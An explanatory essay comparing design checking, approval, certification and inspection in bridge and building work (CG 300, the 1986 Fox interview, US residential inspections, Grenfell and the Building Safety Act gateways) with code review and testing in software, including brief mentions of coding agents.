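# Checking in Civil Engineering and in Software: How Far the Comparison Holds

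## What the comparison between software and civil engineering claims

Civil engineering is the design and construction of bridges, buildings, tunnels and similar works. Software engineering is the organised design, writing and upkeep of computer programs. Both fields make things that strangers rely on but cannot judge. A driver cannot see the steel inside a bridge deck, and a bank's customer never sees the program that moves the money. Both fields therefore have checkpoints before the work is used, where someone other than the maker reviews it, tests it or decides whether it may go ahead.

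Some people compare software with civil engineering to criticize programmers, claiming that software fails because they lack the discipline of bridge builders. emptywheel's blog post *Software is a Long Con* is a parable in which bridge builders shrug off collapses as programmers shrug off bugs, saying that people need bridges and careful work would take too long. Others use the comparison to reassure, arguing that people may use software without checking it because they cross bridges every day without checking the engineers' calculations.

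A careful form of the reassurance goes back at least to the 1990s. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, concluded from a survey of software practice that programmers achieved reliability with much the same techniques as other engineers: managed design reviews, targeted tests, and the steady removal of errors from products already in wide use. Hoare wrote that incorrect programs had turned out to be a "far less serious" problem than the experts had predicted (quoted by the computer scientist Regehr). In 2026 both programmers and users hear the reassurance. AI systems called coding agents now write much of the code, and the technical publisher O'Reilly describes the profession as divided over whether engineers should still read it. Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, treats some of this code like another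 team's software, which an engineer uses without reading. Kindel (2026), in *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief*, likens it to the output of a compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions.

### The 1968 conference

Software makers have been compared unfavourably with engineers since at least October 1968, when the NATO Science Committee sponsored a working conference at Garmisch, in Germany, on the troubles of large programs. More than fifty people from eleven countries attended. The organisers titled it "software engineering", a phrase that hardly anyone then used. *The 1968/69 NATO Software Engineering Reports* (Randell, 1996) traces the idea to the conference chairman, Fritz Bauer. According to *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969), the edited record of the meeting, the organisers meant the phrase to provoke by implying that software makers needed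 the theoretical foundations and practical disciplines of the older branches of engineering.

Several participants made similar comparisons. Doug McIlroy placed software production "somewhere below the more backward construction industries" on the scale of industrialisation. Graham said that programmers built systems as the Wright brothers built aeroplanes, by making the whole thing, pushing it off a cliff, letting it crash and starting again. Peter Naur, more favourably, thought software designers resembled the architects and civil engineers who plan towns and industrial plants, and could look to them for ideas about design.

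All three were talking about how people design and produce software. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said nobody could establish a program's quality after it was written, because its correctness depended so heavily on its structure. This fits poorly with the reproach, because if he was right, programmers who adopted bridge builders' checkpoints would gain little unless they also changed how they built programs.

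The historian Haigh (2010), in *Dijkstra's Crisis*, thinks histories overstate the conference's importance when they treat it, as they often do, as the birth of a profession. The organisers came from a dissident faction in the project to design Algol, a programming language, and their own work on compilers and similar systems had shaped their outlook. No manager responsible for a company's ordinary business programs attended. Haigh argues that talk of a "software crisis" spread mainly after a lecture Dijkstra gave in 1972. The meeting is therefore good evidence of what specialists in difficult systems felt in 1968, but it reveals little about software such as payroll programs, where one participant said there was no crisis at all.

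### The interview with Gerard Fox

In November 1985 two computer scientists, Alfred Spector and David Gifford, interviewed the bridge designer Gerard Fox to see how far the parallel held. They published the conversation in April 1986 as *A Computer Science Perspective of Bridge Design*. Fox was a partner in the American consulting firm Howard, Needles, Tammen and Bergendoff (HNTB) and had designed bridges for 38 years. He divided the work into preliminary design, main design and construction.

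In the United States, government agencies commission most highway bridges. In Fox's day, the agency heard from three or four consulting firms and chose one, traditionally for its experience and staff, without considering the design fee. For a large bridge, two or three engineers sketched ideas together for a few days, developed three or four alternatives, estimated the cost of each and usually recommended one. The client studied the report, and the public might comment at a hearing. About a year could pass before the main design began.

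The main design started with criteria for the loads the bridge must carry and the stress its steel and concrete may bear. Much of this came from a national specification that state bridge engineers revised every year. The engineers then made a mathematical model of the bridge and applied the loads in combination, leaving out combinations that could not occur, such as traffic during a full hurricane. They sized the components first and then the connections between them, where Fox had learned from experience that a lot can go wrong. They also allowed a safety factor, the ratio of a structure's calculated strength to the load its designers expect it to carry, which Fox said was generally 1.8. The finished design for a large bridge was 50 to 200 drawings with written specifications, complete enough for a separate company to build from.

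That company won the job by competitive bidding. It redrew everything in finer detail, down to each bolt hole, and the design firm reviewed the new drawings. Sometimes the design firm also kept inspectors on site to verify that the contractor was following the design. After the bridge opened, the rules called for a general inspection every year and perhaps an in-depth one every five years or so.

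Fox's example was the Penang Bridge in Malaysia. HNTB took on the preliminary work in 1976, reported on five designs in August 1977, drew up two of them in full and submitted the final design in 1981. The Korean firm Hyundai won the construction contract in 1982, and the bridge opened in September 1985. When Hyundai proposed replacing wire cables with bars to save money, both the client and the design firm had to agree, and the design firm reran part of its analysis.

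"Good engineers check everything," Fox told his interviewers. An engineer who had not worked on the design checked it, usually before anyone made the drawings, and an engineer checked the drawings too. A senior engineer then reviewed the finished set for completeness. Every calculation sheet needed signatures on its "made by" and "checked by" lines. When a computer had done the calculations, the checking engineer looked at printouts of the inputs and outputs and certified that the inputs were right. Nobody verified the program itself each time, though Fox agreed that a mistake in a program could have "dire results".

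This is an independent check, in which someone who did not produce a design examines it. Its value depends partly on whether the checker is just a different person from the designer or also belongs to a different team or organisation. Fox's "checked by" line required only another engineer, who had the designer's sheet while checking. In the strong form, the checker redoes the analysis without seeing the designer's calculations.

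When asked what he disliked about the design process, Fox first named checking, which he thought could be more rigorous. He said a checker can fall into "the trap of checking what the initial designer did" and never look for anything missing from the design. He hoped that some automatic device might help.

The trap also exists outside calculation sheets. Starr (1998), a software reviewer, cites the Alexander L. Kielland, an oil platform that capsized in the North Sea in 1980, killing 123 workers. An independent agency had classed it as fit for use, although it went to sea with a crack about three inches long in a structural member. The inspectors may have missed the crack because they didn't look at that part of the brace, which nobody thought was critical. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Structural Engineer's Other Job*, reports a small software equivalent. When users clicked a button to say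 they would attend a show, a post was supposed to appear telling their friends. The automated tests passed, and the code looked right when Meiklejohn read it. A few days later he noticed that the feed of posts had gone quiet.

Spector and Gifford concluded that structural engineers routinely check each other's work at every stage, from calculations to construction drawings, and that this process seemed more formal than that of many software groups. They attributed the reliability of bridges only partly to this discipline. Bridges also appeared to have far fewer ways to fail than computer systems, and their designs were simpler, at least as measured by the person-years that went into them. The evidence on checking was one engineer's account of one firm, HNTB, and Spector and Gifford's own impression of software groups. The account describes HNTB's procedure but doesn't include how many errors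 the checking caught.

Later writers stated the comparison less cautiously. The Standish Group's *CHAOS* (1995), a much-quoted survey of software projects, gives the premise of the 1986 article as being that bridges normally come in on time and on budget and do not fall down, while software never arrives on time and always breaks. Spector and Gifford had written only that bridges rarely fall down, and Fox had told them that perhaps 100 old small bridges fail in any given year. As a counterexample on schedules and budgets, Starr cites the Humber Bridge in England, which its builders expected to finish in four years for £23 million. It took nine years, and by the end the project had about £145 million in debt.

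In *Bridges and Software*, Vanderburg objects both to those who want software to be more like bridge building and to those who insist that it is nothing like it, because both imagine bridge building as predictable and dull. Motorway overpasses may be routine, as are simple database programs, but the Swiss engineer Robert Maillart built concrete forms that the mathematics of his day could not analyse, and verified them by rolling barrels full of concrete over models.

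### From a proposed change to a release

Software keeps changing while it is in use, so the checkpoints usually apply to a single change, perhaps a few lines long. A developer or a coding agent writes the change and proposes it to the team. In automated testing, a machine runs the program on chosen inputs, usually after every change, and compares the results with the expected ones. In code review, which comes next, someone other than the author reads the change before the team accepts it. The team gathers accepted changes into a release, which a person or a rule in the release system approves. Many teams use a staged rollout, releasing to a small share of users first so that they can withdraw the change before it reaches the rest. The whole process can take less than a day.

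Teams vary a good deal in how much of this they do and who does it. In Kindel's version, people write the specification, and AI agents write the program and its tests and review one another's code. People then try out the running product but almost never read the code.

### Five acts that the comparison merges

Spector and Gifford counted site inspection as part of "checking". Meiklejohn (2026), in *Software Engineering Is Becoming Civil Engineering*, matches the inspection of a bridge over its lifetime with both code review and the monitoring of a running program, which are quite different. Such loose terms make it easy to credit one field with a safeguard that only the other has, so five acts need separate names.

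| Act | What someone does | In bridge work | Nearest thing in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Examines a design for errors | A second engineer goes over the calculations | Code review |
| Approving | Gives permission to go on | The client chooses a design | A reviewer accepts a change; a manager allows a release |
| Certifying | Signs a declaration that work complies | The checking engineer vouches for the computer inputs | Rare in ordinary software |
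| Inspecting | Examines the physical work | Inspectors watch construction, then look for cracks in service | None; monitoring comes closest |
| Testing | Tries the thing, or a model of it, and observes the result | A model goes into a wind tunnel | Automated testing, staged rollout |

Approval does not require thorough checking. A client can approve a bridge design without redoing any of the calculations, and a reviewer can accept a code change after a glance. Unlike checking, approval includes the power to stop the work. That power is strongest at a hold point, a stage that work may not legally or contractually pass until someone else has accepted it. In UK highway practice, an approval in principle, the signed agreement on design criteria and methods, comes before detailed design. A software team can also block a release until the tests pass, but in ordinary software the team sets that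 rule for itself and can lift it.

A certificate is a signed declaration by a qualified person that a design, a check or finished work complies with what the parties agreed. Ordinary software tends to come with a disclaimer instead. De Programmatica Ipsum's *fitness for purpose* points to the common licence that supplies a program "as is", with no warranty that it suits any particular purpose. Coding agents have made it more important to know who answers for the work. Willison is uneasy about unread code partly because a human team has a reputation to lose and an agent has none. Osmani (2026), in *Own the Outer Loop*, wants somebody to be able to explain exactly what changed and why it was safe. That is close to what a certificate declares, though without the signature or the qualification.

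The word "inspection" means different things in the two fields. A site inspection is an examination of physical work during or after construction, and it is needed because a contractor can depart from a good drawing. Programmers use "code inspection" to mean a formal, scheduled code review with set roles and recorded defects, which is a form of checking.

Both fields test, but bridge engineers test sparingly because physical tests are expensive, and they rely on calculation for what they don't test. Fox put the price of a wind-tunnel test at $30,000 to $50,000, and a one-tenth scale model of a 750-foot span had cost $750,000. A software team can run thousands of tests on the actual product every time someone edits a line of code.

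Once the five acts are separated, the comparison depends on which of them each field performs and how well they work, and evidence can settle both questions. For checking, the most important figure is the detection rate, the share of existing errors that a given check finds. Fox gave no detection rate for bridges, and his interviewers gave none for software.

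## How the design of a bridge is checked and approved

Gerard Fox described how one American firm checked its own work. On the UK's main roads, the public bodies that own the roads impose a procedure on every firm that designs a bridge for them. Engineers call it CG 300, after its number in the national design manual. It is published in full as *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025) by National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and major trunk roads. National Highways' counterparts in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland use the same document, with their own annexes. Most other highway authorities also follow the process, according to Bridge Forum's *DMRB CG 300 technical approval of highway structures*, though each may have its own guidance on how and when to apply it.

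The steps below come from version 0.2.1 of CG 300, dated February 2025, which National Highways has since replaced. Standards for Highways lists CG 300 among 52 documents that changed to match a new specification for road construction, and its *General Principles & Scheme Governance* dates a batch of republished manual documents to September 2025. The part of the specification related to CG 300 covers minor structures, such as lighting columns and sign posts, so the steps for a large bridge have probably stayed much the same.

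### The collapses behind the procedure

The procedure goes back to the early 1970s, after four large steel bridges failed during construction within about two years. All four were box girder bridges, whose main beam is a long hollow box of thin steel plates stiffened by ribs. A thin plate in compression can buckle, or fold out of line, at a load far below what would crush the steel. In November 1969 a bridge over the Danube in Vienna buckled without killing anyone. In June 1970 a half-built span at Milford Haven in Wales fell and four workers died. That October, 35 people died when a span of the West Gate Bridge over the Yarra in Melbourne collapsed. Another 13 died in November 1971 at a bridge over the Rhine at Koblenz.

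At the West Gate Bridge, crews had assembled the span in two halves, side by side. When they went to join them, one half was about 11 cm higher than the other. They weighed the high side down with concrete blocks, which made a plate buckle, and they were removing bolts to let the plate flatten when the span collapsed. A royal commission blamed both the structural design and the contractor's method of erection. An engineer who checked only the strength of the finished bridge would have had no reason to consider a span that was loaded with concrete blocks and missing some of its bolts.

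The British government set up an inquiry into how engineers designed and erected such bridges, chaired by the physicist Alec Merrison, which reported in 1973. National Highways traces three changes to the collapses and the Merrison report. The transport ministry continued to examine a designer's criteria and methods but stopped examining the computations. It began to require a certificate that someone independent had checked the design and the computations. For all but minor structures, it also had to agree the type of bridge, the materials and the methods of analysis at a separate early stage, called approval in principle.

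Ministry engineers would therefore judge whether the designer's assumptions were sound, and an independent checker would check the numbers. CG 300 still divides the work this way. The ministry also wanted the building process checked independently. The Standards for Highways (2002) edition of the procedure refers to a separate document, BE 1/74, on the independent checking of erection proposals and temporary works for major structures.

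### Categories 0 to 3

Under CG 300 every structure belongs to one of four categories, and the category determines how far the checker must stand from the designer.

| Category | Typical structures | Who may check | Approval in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Single spans under 5 m; retaining walls from 1.5 m to under 2.5 m; most sign posts and lighting columns | Another engineer, who may be from the design team | Not needed |
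| 1 | Single spans from 5 m to under 20 m that cross at close to a right angle; retaining walls from 2.5 m to under 7 m | Another engineer, who may be from the design team | Needed, unless the authority agrees that it adds no value |
| 2 | Everything that fits none of the other categories | A separate check team, which may be from the same organisation | Needed, unless the authority agrees that it adds no value |
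| 3 | Any span over 50 m; movable bridges; bridges with suspension systems; post-tensioned concrete; difficult foundations; novel designs | A check team from a separate organisation, which the authority must agree | Needed |

The designer proposes the category, and the technical approval authority accepts it or asks for a different one. The boundaries between categories are not rigid. The authority considers what a failure would do, how complex the design is and what the structure will cost over its life.

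Structures in categories 0 and 1 must fully follow the published standards. If the designer wants a departure, meaning something the standards forbid or do not cover, the authority reviews the category and typically raises it to 2. Designers use departures to introduce new techniques and research findings, so an unusual small bridge generally gets a more independent check than an ordinary one of the same size.

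The approval authority is often the road's owner, but consultants may do the work. Essex County Council's *Technical Approval of Third Party Structures* (2021) names the council as the authority for structures that others build over, under or beside its roads. The council employed the consulting engineers Ringway Jacobs to run the procedure and make recommendations. According to Essex Highways' *Technical Approval of Third Party Structures Guidance for Applicants V15*, developers have to confirm the structure's category with the authority before they apply. Once they have agreed the form of the structure, they must send its details to the planning authority before starting technical approval. Planning consent and technical approval are separate decisions, and neither replaces the other.

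### One bridge from first options to first traffic

Suppose National Highways wants a steel box-girder bridge, the same kind as the ones that collapsed, to carry a main road over a river. Its longest span is 120 m, long enough to put it in category 3.

The designer, which in CG 300 means an organisation, first writes an options report comparing the realistic types of bridge on matters such as cost, risk, durability and ease of construction. Once the client has chosen one, the designer drafts the approval in principle. The draft describes the site and the proposed structure, the loads and other design criteria, the methods of analysis, the ground conditions and the arrangements for checking. It lists every standard that the designer will use and any departures from them. It also lists hazards, but only those that an experienced contractor would not notice or that need special attention.

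The designer proposes a checking firm, and the authority must agree that the firm has the relevant experience and competence. The checking firm must agree and sign the draft approval in principle before the authority does, so it can object to a poor assumption before anyone has spent months on calculations based on it.

The authority's engineers then go through the criteria and the proposed methods. They agree how long the bridge should last, and judge whether the site investigation is adequate. They must also be satisfied that the designer has considered matters such as safety, access for later inspections, water management, whole-life cost and eventual demolition. They settle any point on which the designer and the checker differ. When they are satisfied, the authority signs. Its agreement lasts three years, and if construction has not started by then, the designer must review the document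 and submit it again. If the designer later deviates from what the parties agreed, the approval in principle becomes invalid, and the authority must agree a revision.

The detailed design should begin only at this point. The designer works out the forces in each part of the bridge, sizes the plates, ribs and connections, and produces drawings and specifications. The checking firm does its own analysis, and the two firms may work in parallel. The checker must examine all aspects of the design, including whether the drawings accurately reflect the calculations. If the checker thinks something has to change, it tells both the designer and the authority. Any disagreement the two firms cannot resolve goes to the authority immediately.

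When both firms have finished, two people from each sign a certificate. One is the team leader, who must be a chartered engineer or the equivalent, and the other is a principal, a senior representative authorised to sign for the firm. They give their positions and qualifications, and declare that the work is complete and that the firm used due professional skill and care. One firm must be responsible for the whole design, even where specialists have designed parts of it, because otherwise two sound parts could meet at a joint that nobody had considered.

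Construction may not proceed until the authority has formally accepted these certificates. This is a true hold point, because neither the designer nor the contractor can lift it.

During construction, an organisation named in the contract, the works examiner, independently examines the contractor's work. It must tell the authority about any amendment that affects the structure. The designer records the amendment in an addendum to the approval in principle, and the parties revise the certificates. If the contractor plans to erect the bridge in a way that would leave stresses in it that differ from those the designer expected, the authority must accept the addendum or new certificates before erection begins. Erection proposals and temporary works that could affect a public road or path need their own technical approval, normally in category 2 or 3.

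Loading one of the two misaligned halves with concrete, as the crew did in Melbourne, changes the erection procedure, and under CG 300 someone would have to check the new one. That check depends on people on the site recognising the change as structural and telling the works examiner or the designer.

The last step is the construction compliance certificate. A representative of the contractor and principals of both the contractor and the works examiner sign it to confirm that the finished work complies with the agreed documents. The public may not use the bridge until the authority has accepted the certificate.

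### Why the checker does not see the calculations

CG 300 requires the checker to build their own analytical models and do their own analysis. The designer and checker may not exchange calculation sheets or similar work. This rule also applies to the lower categories, although it is presumably harder to follow when the checker and designer work in the same team. In Fox's firm, by contrast, the checker had the designer's calculation sheet and signed it.

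Take a beam of length L that rests freely on a support at each end and carries a load of w on every metre. The total load is wL, so each support pushes up with half of it, wL/2. The bending moment is the turning effect that the beam has to resist at a given point, and it is greatest in the middle. Measured from there, the push of one support acts at a distance of L/2. The load on that half of the beam, also wL/2, turns the other way and acts on average at a distance of L/4. The peak moment is therefore

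M = (wL/2)(L/2) − (wL/2)(L/4) = wL²/8.

For a 20 m beam carrying 20 kilonewtons per metre (kN/m), this gives 20 × 20² / 8 = 1,000 kilonewton-metres (kNm). A designer who divides by 10 instead gets 800 kNm. The slip is easy to make because engineers use wL²/10 as a rough figure for beams that run over several supports.

Now suppose that a second engineer checks the designer's sheet. It has 20 × 20² / 10 = 800, and the arithmetic and units are correct. On the next line the designer picks a steel section that can resist 800 kNm with the proper margin. A checker who only confirms that each line follows from the one above will find nothing wrong, which is the trap Fox described. The error is in the choice of formula, and the checker will notice it only by asking whether 10 is the right divisor.

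A checker without the sheet has to decide how the beam is supported, choose or derive the formula, and calculate the result, which will be 1,000 kNm. The two results then differ by 200 kNm, and somebody has to explain why. The checker could make the same mistake independently, but that is less likely than a checker accepting a plausible mistake on the sheet.

The mistake may never be noticed after the bridge opens. With the safety factor of 1.8 that Fox gave, a beam designed for 800 kNm can resist 1,440 kNm. Its real load produces 1,000 kNm, so it still has a margin of 1.44 and would stand for years, apparently sound. But it would lack some of the strength meant to cover heavier lorries, corrosion or bad workmanship, and a second mistake in the same place could use up the rest.

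A fresh calculation gives less protection when both firms start from the same wrong number. If the beam will carry 25 kN/m but the approval in principle gives 20, the designer and the checker will both get 1,000 instead of 1,250. The checker's chance to find the error came earlier, when it read and signed the approval in principle, which someone else had written.

Software can produce the same kind of agreement, because if the designer and the checker run the same program, a fault in it could mislead both of them. CG 300 requires each of them to make sure that their programs are accurate and suitable for the job. This goes further than the practice at Fox's firm, where nobody verified the program each time. CG 300 also allows the two firms to use different methods of analysis, but does not require them to.

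The rule also allows the designer and checker to consult each other during the work to make sure that their results are comparable. This is useful because two computer models of a real bridge rarely give identical figures, and the engineers have to decide which differences matter. But a checker who gets 1,000 and hears before finishing that the designer got 800 may start looking for reasons why 1,000 is too high. The check can then lose some of the independence that the rule is meant to protect, even if neither firm shows the other its calculations.

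The example shows how a fresh calculation can catch an error that reading misses. How often this happens with real engineers has to be measured by experiment. National Highways gives no detection rate and writes only that the procedure "should reduce the possibility of errors" that make a structure unfit for use.

### What approval does not cover

The authority's signature on an approval in principle means that it agrees with the basis of the design, not that it has checked the calculations. Calculations and detailed drawings do not belong in the submission, and National Highways states that the authority will not review any it receives. When the authority later accepts the certificates, it relies on declarations from two firms, each made through qualified people, that they did their work properly.

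After the authority approves the design, the designer and the checker, who did the analysis, remain responsible for the validity of their methods, the correctness of their arithmetic and the accuracy of the drawings. A mistake in a beam formula would still be theirs even if the authority had accepted every certificate.

The procedure also covers some components less fully than others. If a structure or product carries the CE or UKCA mark and the designer uses it as intended, the authority accepts the manufacturer's declared performance and confirms only that this performance is good enough for the job. The procedure covers installation on site but not manufacture.

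An interim certificate may let traffic onto a bridge before the final one is ready. It can follow the same model as the final certificate, leaving out the references to as-constructed drawings and steel-bar schedules, which contractors typically complete after the building work. The contractor and the works examiner would still declare that the work complies, but the authority would not yet have the full record of what the contractor built, which later engineers will need when they assess or repair the bridge.

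Despite these limits, the independent check is more than a formality, but its value depends on how the checking firm does the work. In 2018 a new footbridge in Florida collapsed even though a separate firm had reviewed its design.

### Who appoints the checker, and who pays

For a category 3 bridge in the UK, the designer proposes the checker and the authority accepts or rejects the proposal. CG 300's rules on checking do not cover payment, so the contract determines who pays the checker, and in practice the designer or the contractor often hires the checking firm. That firm may hope for more work from the company whose design it is checking. The authority's right to refuse a checker limits this conflict of interest, and so does the checker's duty to report necessary changes to the authority as well as to the designer.

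The wider European standard, EN 1990, is looser. It is the first of the Eurocodes, the common European standards for structural design, and its advisory Annex B sets out three design supervision levels. At the lowest, the designer checks their own work. At the middle level, other people check it under their own organisation's procedures. At the highest, a different organisation checks it. The level depends on the consequences of failure, so a greenhouse might have the lowest, an office block the middle one and a concert hall the highest.

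Level 3 resembles category 3 in the UK, and level 2 roughly corresponds to categories 1 and 2. The lowest level has no counterpart in CG 300, which requires a second engineer even for a 4 m culvert. Annex B leaves the question of who appoints and pays the checker to national rules and contracts.

EN 1990 helps explain why designs are checked even though they already have a safety factor. Its factors allow for heavier loads and weaker steel or concrete than expected. According to its Annex C, the real frequency of failure depends significantly on human error, which the factors do not take into account. A wrong divisor in a calculation is one such error. For structures in the highest class, EN 1990 therefore normally favours more supervision and inspection over a larger factor on the loads.

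Germany goes furthest in separating the checker from the designer. Each of its sixteen states has its own building law and recognises individual checking engineers (*Prüfingenieure*) after a board has examined their qualifications and experience. Traditionally, when a building needs such a check, the local building authority appoints the engineer, who acts on the state's behalf and must not have taken part in the design. The owner pays the engineer's fee through the authority, on an official scale based largely on the cost and difficulty of the structure. Some states let the owner of certain buildings hire a recognised expert directly, which weakens the separation. For a bridge on a federal road, the road administration is normally the client, and it appoints and pays the checking engineer itself.

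Neither the designer nor the contractor therefore chooses the checker of a German federal road bridge, whereas in Britain they can, subject to the authority's agreement. However, the German engineer receives and examines the designer's calculations, which CG 300 forbids. In the beam example, the engineer would have the sheet showing 800 from the start, and whether they caught the slip would depend on whether they also calculated the moment independently. For this reason, German checking engineers commonly run their own comparison calculations, particularly on complicated structures.

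## How a house or a block of flats is approved and inspected

Engineers reserve fully independent calculations for large or unusual structures. An ordinary American house often has no structural calculations of its own to check. Its safety depends on standard dimensions that the builder takes from a code book, and on a local official who visits the site several times during the work. Most construction is closer to such a house than to the bridges people tend to picture when they compare software with construction.

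Most American states and cities base their rules for houses on the International Residential Code (IRC), which covers detached houses for one or two families and townhouses, up to three storeys. The International Code Council, an association of building officials and others in the industry, publishes a new edition every three years. The IRC is a model code, so it has no legal force until a state, county or city adopts it, usually with amendments.

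### One house from permit to occupancy

A builder planning a two-storey timber-framed house applies to the local building department for a permit and submits drawings. A plans examiner compares the drawings with the code, and if they comply the department issues the permit. The Town of Cave Creek, Arizona, tells builders in its checklist *Footings and Foundations* to keep the permit and the approved plans on site where the inspector can reach them.

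The inspector's first visit is to check the footing, the strip of concrete under the walls that spreads the weight of the house over the soil. The crew digs a trench, sets up any moulds for the concrete and ties the steel reinforcing bars in place. The builder then calls the inspector and waits for the visit before pouring the concrete. In St. Mary's County, Maryland, the inspector checks the footing's depth, width, reinforcement and position on the lot, and the strength of the soil (St. Mary's County, 2023).

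A footing's width is easier to check before the concrete is poured. In the IRC's 2006 edition, the footing under a two-storey timber-framed house had to be at least 15 inches wide on soil that can bear 1,500 pounds per square foot. Each foot of that footing's length covers 1.25 square feet, so the soil beneath it can carry 1,500 × 1.25 = 1,875 pounds. If the crew digs the trench only 12 inches wide, the same 1,875 pounds could press on a single square foot, which is 25% more than the soil should bear. An inspector with a tape measure can find this mistake in a minute while the trench is open. Once the concrete has set, someone has to dig to find it, and the steel inside is even harder to examine.

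The footing is therefore a hold point that neither the builder nor the owner can waive. In St. Mary's County, the permit applicant must keep the work exposed until the inspector has seen it, and the county does not pay to remove anything that covers it. In Georgia, Fayette County's *Types of Inspections* requires a builder who has covered work too early to either expose it again or have an engineer evaluate it and sign it off.

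When the frame is up, plumbers, electricians and heating installers run their pipes, cables and ducts through it, and the inspector checks these services before anyone closes the walls. Under eCode360's *Types of inspections*, a local version of the code, the inspector examines the frame only after those services have passed and the roof, bracing and fire barriers are in place. This order makes sense because plumbers and electricians drill and notch the timbers, and may badly cut a joist in a frame that was sound. Where the code requires a fire-resisting wall between two homes, the inspector checks the wallboard before anyone tapes over its joints and fasteners.

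In Topeka, Kansas, the final inspection comes after the work is complete and before anyone moves in (Topeka Municipal Code, 2023). If the house passes, the building official issues a certificate of occupancy, without which nobody may lawfully live there.

This certificate is weaker than the ones that designers and checkers sign for a British bridge, because the official who issues it has seen the house on a few days out of several months and has not analysed its structure. An inspector also cannot excuse a breach of the code. Under the St. Mary's rules, an inspection that purports to excuse one is invalid, so the builder must still comply even if the inspector passed the work.

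### What these steps leave out

The 15-inch width comes from a table, where the builder looks it up by number of storeys and type of soil. Other tables give the size of a floor joist for a given span. Engineers did the calculations once for a range of ordinary houses, and nobody repeats them for each new one. If part of a house falls outside the tables, someone has to design that part individually. The inspectors' checklist in Metro Nashville's *2006 International Residential Inspection Field Guide for 1 & 2 Family Dwellings* has a "Design Required" line for foundation walls. That edition of the code required a design for walls such as those holding back more than four feet of earth with no permanent support at the top or bottom.

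Tables prevent slips like the one in the bridge example, where a designer divided by 10 instead of 8, because the builder does not have to divide anything. But a builder can still read the wrong row, and the soil can be weaker than the table assumes. Without a soil test, the IRC lets the department assume a strength from the type of soil, such as 1,500 pounds per square foot for clay.

The inspector also misses nearly everything that happens between visits. The crew may add water to the concrete to make it flow more easily, which weakens it, and an inspector who saw only the empty trench cannot know that. Good figures on how long visits last are scarce, but the Insurance Services Office, which grades American building departments for insurers, has used ten inspections a day per inspector as its benchmark for adequate staffing. Over an eight-hour day, that allows 48 minutes per inspection,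 including driving and paperwork.

### Special inspections

Larger buildings, including most blocks of flats, come under a different model code, the International Building Code. Its chapter 17 adds special inspections, in which specialists examine work such as structural welding, high-strength bolts, concrete and sprayed fire protection. The architect or engineer in charge lists the inspections the building needs, and the department requires this list before it issues the permit.

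Some special inspections are periodic, and others are continuous, with the inspector present throughout the work. For structural concrete, an inspector may check the reinforcement periodically but has to watch continuously while the crew places the concrete. Someone also takes samples for strength tests. For an ordinary house, nobody has to watch the concrete being placed or take samples.

The owner hires the inspecting firm, which must be independent of the contractor whose work it inspects. An inspector who finds a fault tells the contractor, and if the contractor does not correct it, the inspector reports it to the building official and the designer. The inspector is more independent of the contractor than of the owner, who also wants the building finished. The code allows a developer who is both owner and contractor to hire the inspectors. Hiring a supervisor also does not guarantee a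 sound building, since a consortium was supervising construction of the Bangkok tower that collapsed in 2025.

### Grenfell Tower and the three gateways

On 14 June 2017 a fire killed 72 people in Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London. A refurbishment completed the year before had covered the outside in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. The flames climbed the outside of the building to the roof in under half an hour.

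In England, the work of a building department is called "building control". The building control team at Kensington and Chelsea council handled the refurbishment of Grenfell Tower and issued its completion certificate in 2016. The final report of the public inquiry into the 2017 fire there, published in September 2024, found that the team had failed to make sure the design complied with the building regulations and bore considerable responsibility for the dangerous state of the finished building. The officer in charge told the inquiry that he sometimes had as many as 130 projects at once.

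The inquiry also found a conflict of interest in the system as a whole. The Building Control Independent Panel (2026), which the government set up under the engineer Judith Hackitt on the inquiry's recommendation, reports the inquiry's finding that clients, contractors and even architects regarded building control mainly as a source of advice. The inquiry attributed this partly to competition, because private firms, then called approved inspectors, had a commercial reason to win and keep clients, and councils had to compete with them for the same work. The panel adds that councils have a conflict of their own, because their staff may enforce the rules on large building projects that the councils themselves run.

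The building inspector for the Grenfell refurbishment was a public employee, so the disaster is not direct evidence against private certifiers. It is better evidence that an overworked inspector whose employer is also involved in the project can approve a building that breaks the rules.

The government commissioned a review from Hackitt in the summer of the fire, before the inquiry had finished. Her 2018 report proposed a series of gateways at which a regulator could stop a project. Parliament then passed the Building Safety Act 2022. Its strict regime applies to higher-risk buildings, which the Building Safety Regulator defines as those that have at least seven storeys or are at least 18 metres high, and that either contain two or more homes or are a hospital or care home.

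| Gateway | When it comes | What the regulator judges | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the planning application | Whether the outline scheme takes account of fire safety | The planning authority must consult the regulator but makes the decision itself |
| 2 | Before building work starts | Whether the detailed design complies with the building regulations | Work may not start without approval |
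| 3 | When the work is complete | Whether the finished building complies | Nobody may live in a new block until the regulator issues a completion certificate |

Gateway 1 began in August 2021 under planning law, and the other two began in October 2023. Gateway 2 was the biggest change, because builders could previously start work while building control was still considering their plans. It also requires contractors to get the regulator's agreement before making a major change after approval. At Grenfell, the project team had swapped the zinc panels first proposed for cheaper aluminium ones.

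At gateway 2 a regulator's official leads a team that usually includes a building inspector and a fire specialist, often from the local council and fire service. The team examines whether the design complies, whereas the approval authority for a British bridge relies on certificates from the designer and checker. The regulator has 12 weeks by law to decide on a new building and 8 weeks for work on an existing one.

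### How the gateways have worked

The regulator has missed those limits by a wide margin. In September 2025 two of its officials explained why to a parliamentary committee (House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). Philip White, the chief inspector of buildings, said the regulator had refused quite a few applications because they did not sufficiently demonstrate fire and structural safety. His colleague Chris Griffin-McTiernan said that applications were more numerous and less compliant than expected, and that each took far more hours. It took six weeks to set up the team for a single application before assessment began. Staff also kept their distance from applicants because the inquiry had criticised inspectors for acting as consultants, so simple questions were slow to settle.

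Early in 2024 two private firms stopped providing building control, and 50 projects passed to the regulator by law. None of the firms' information or assessments came with them, so the regulator's staff had to start their checks from the beginning, even though some of the projects were already built and their walls closed.

The regulator responded by hiring more staff and creating an Innovation Unit, which brought more of the expertise in-house and let staff phone designers. Its target for new buildings was 13 weeks, a week more than the law allows. The regulator also made more use of "approval with requirements", according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building Control Approval application data* (2025) for November. This route speeds up approval by letting a builder start with some matters unsettled, which makes the hold point less complete.

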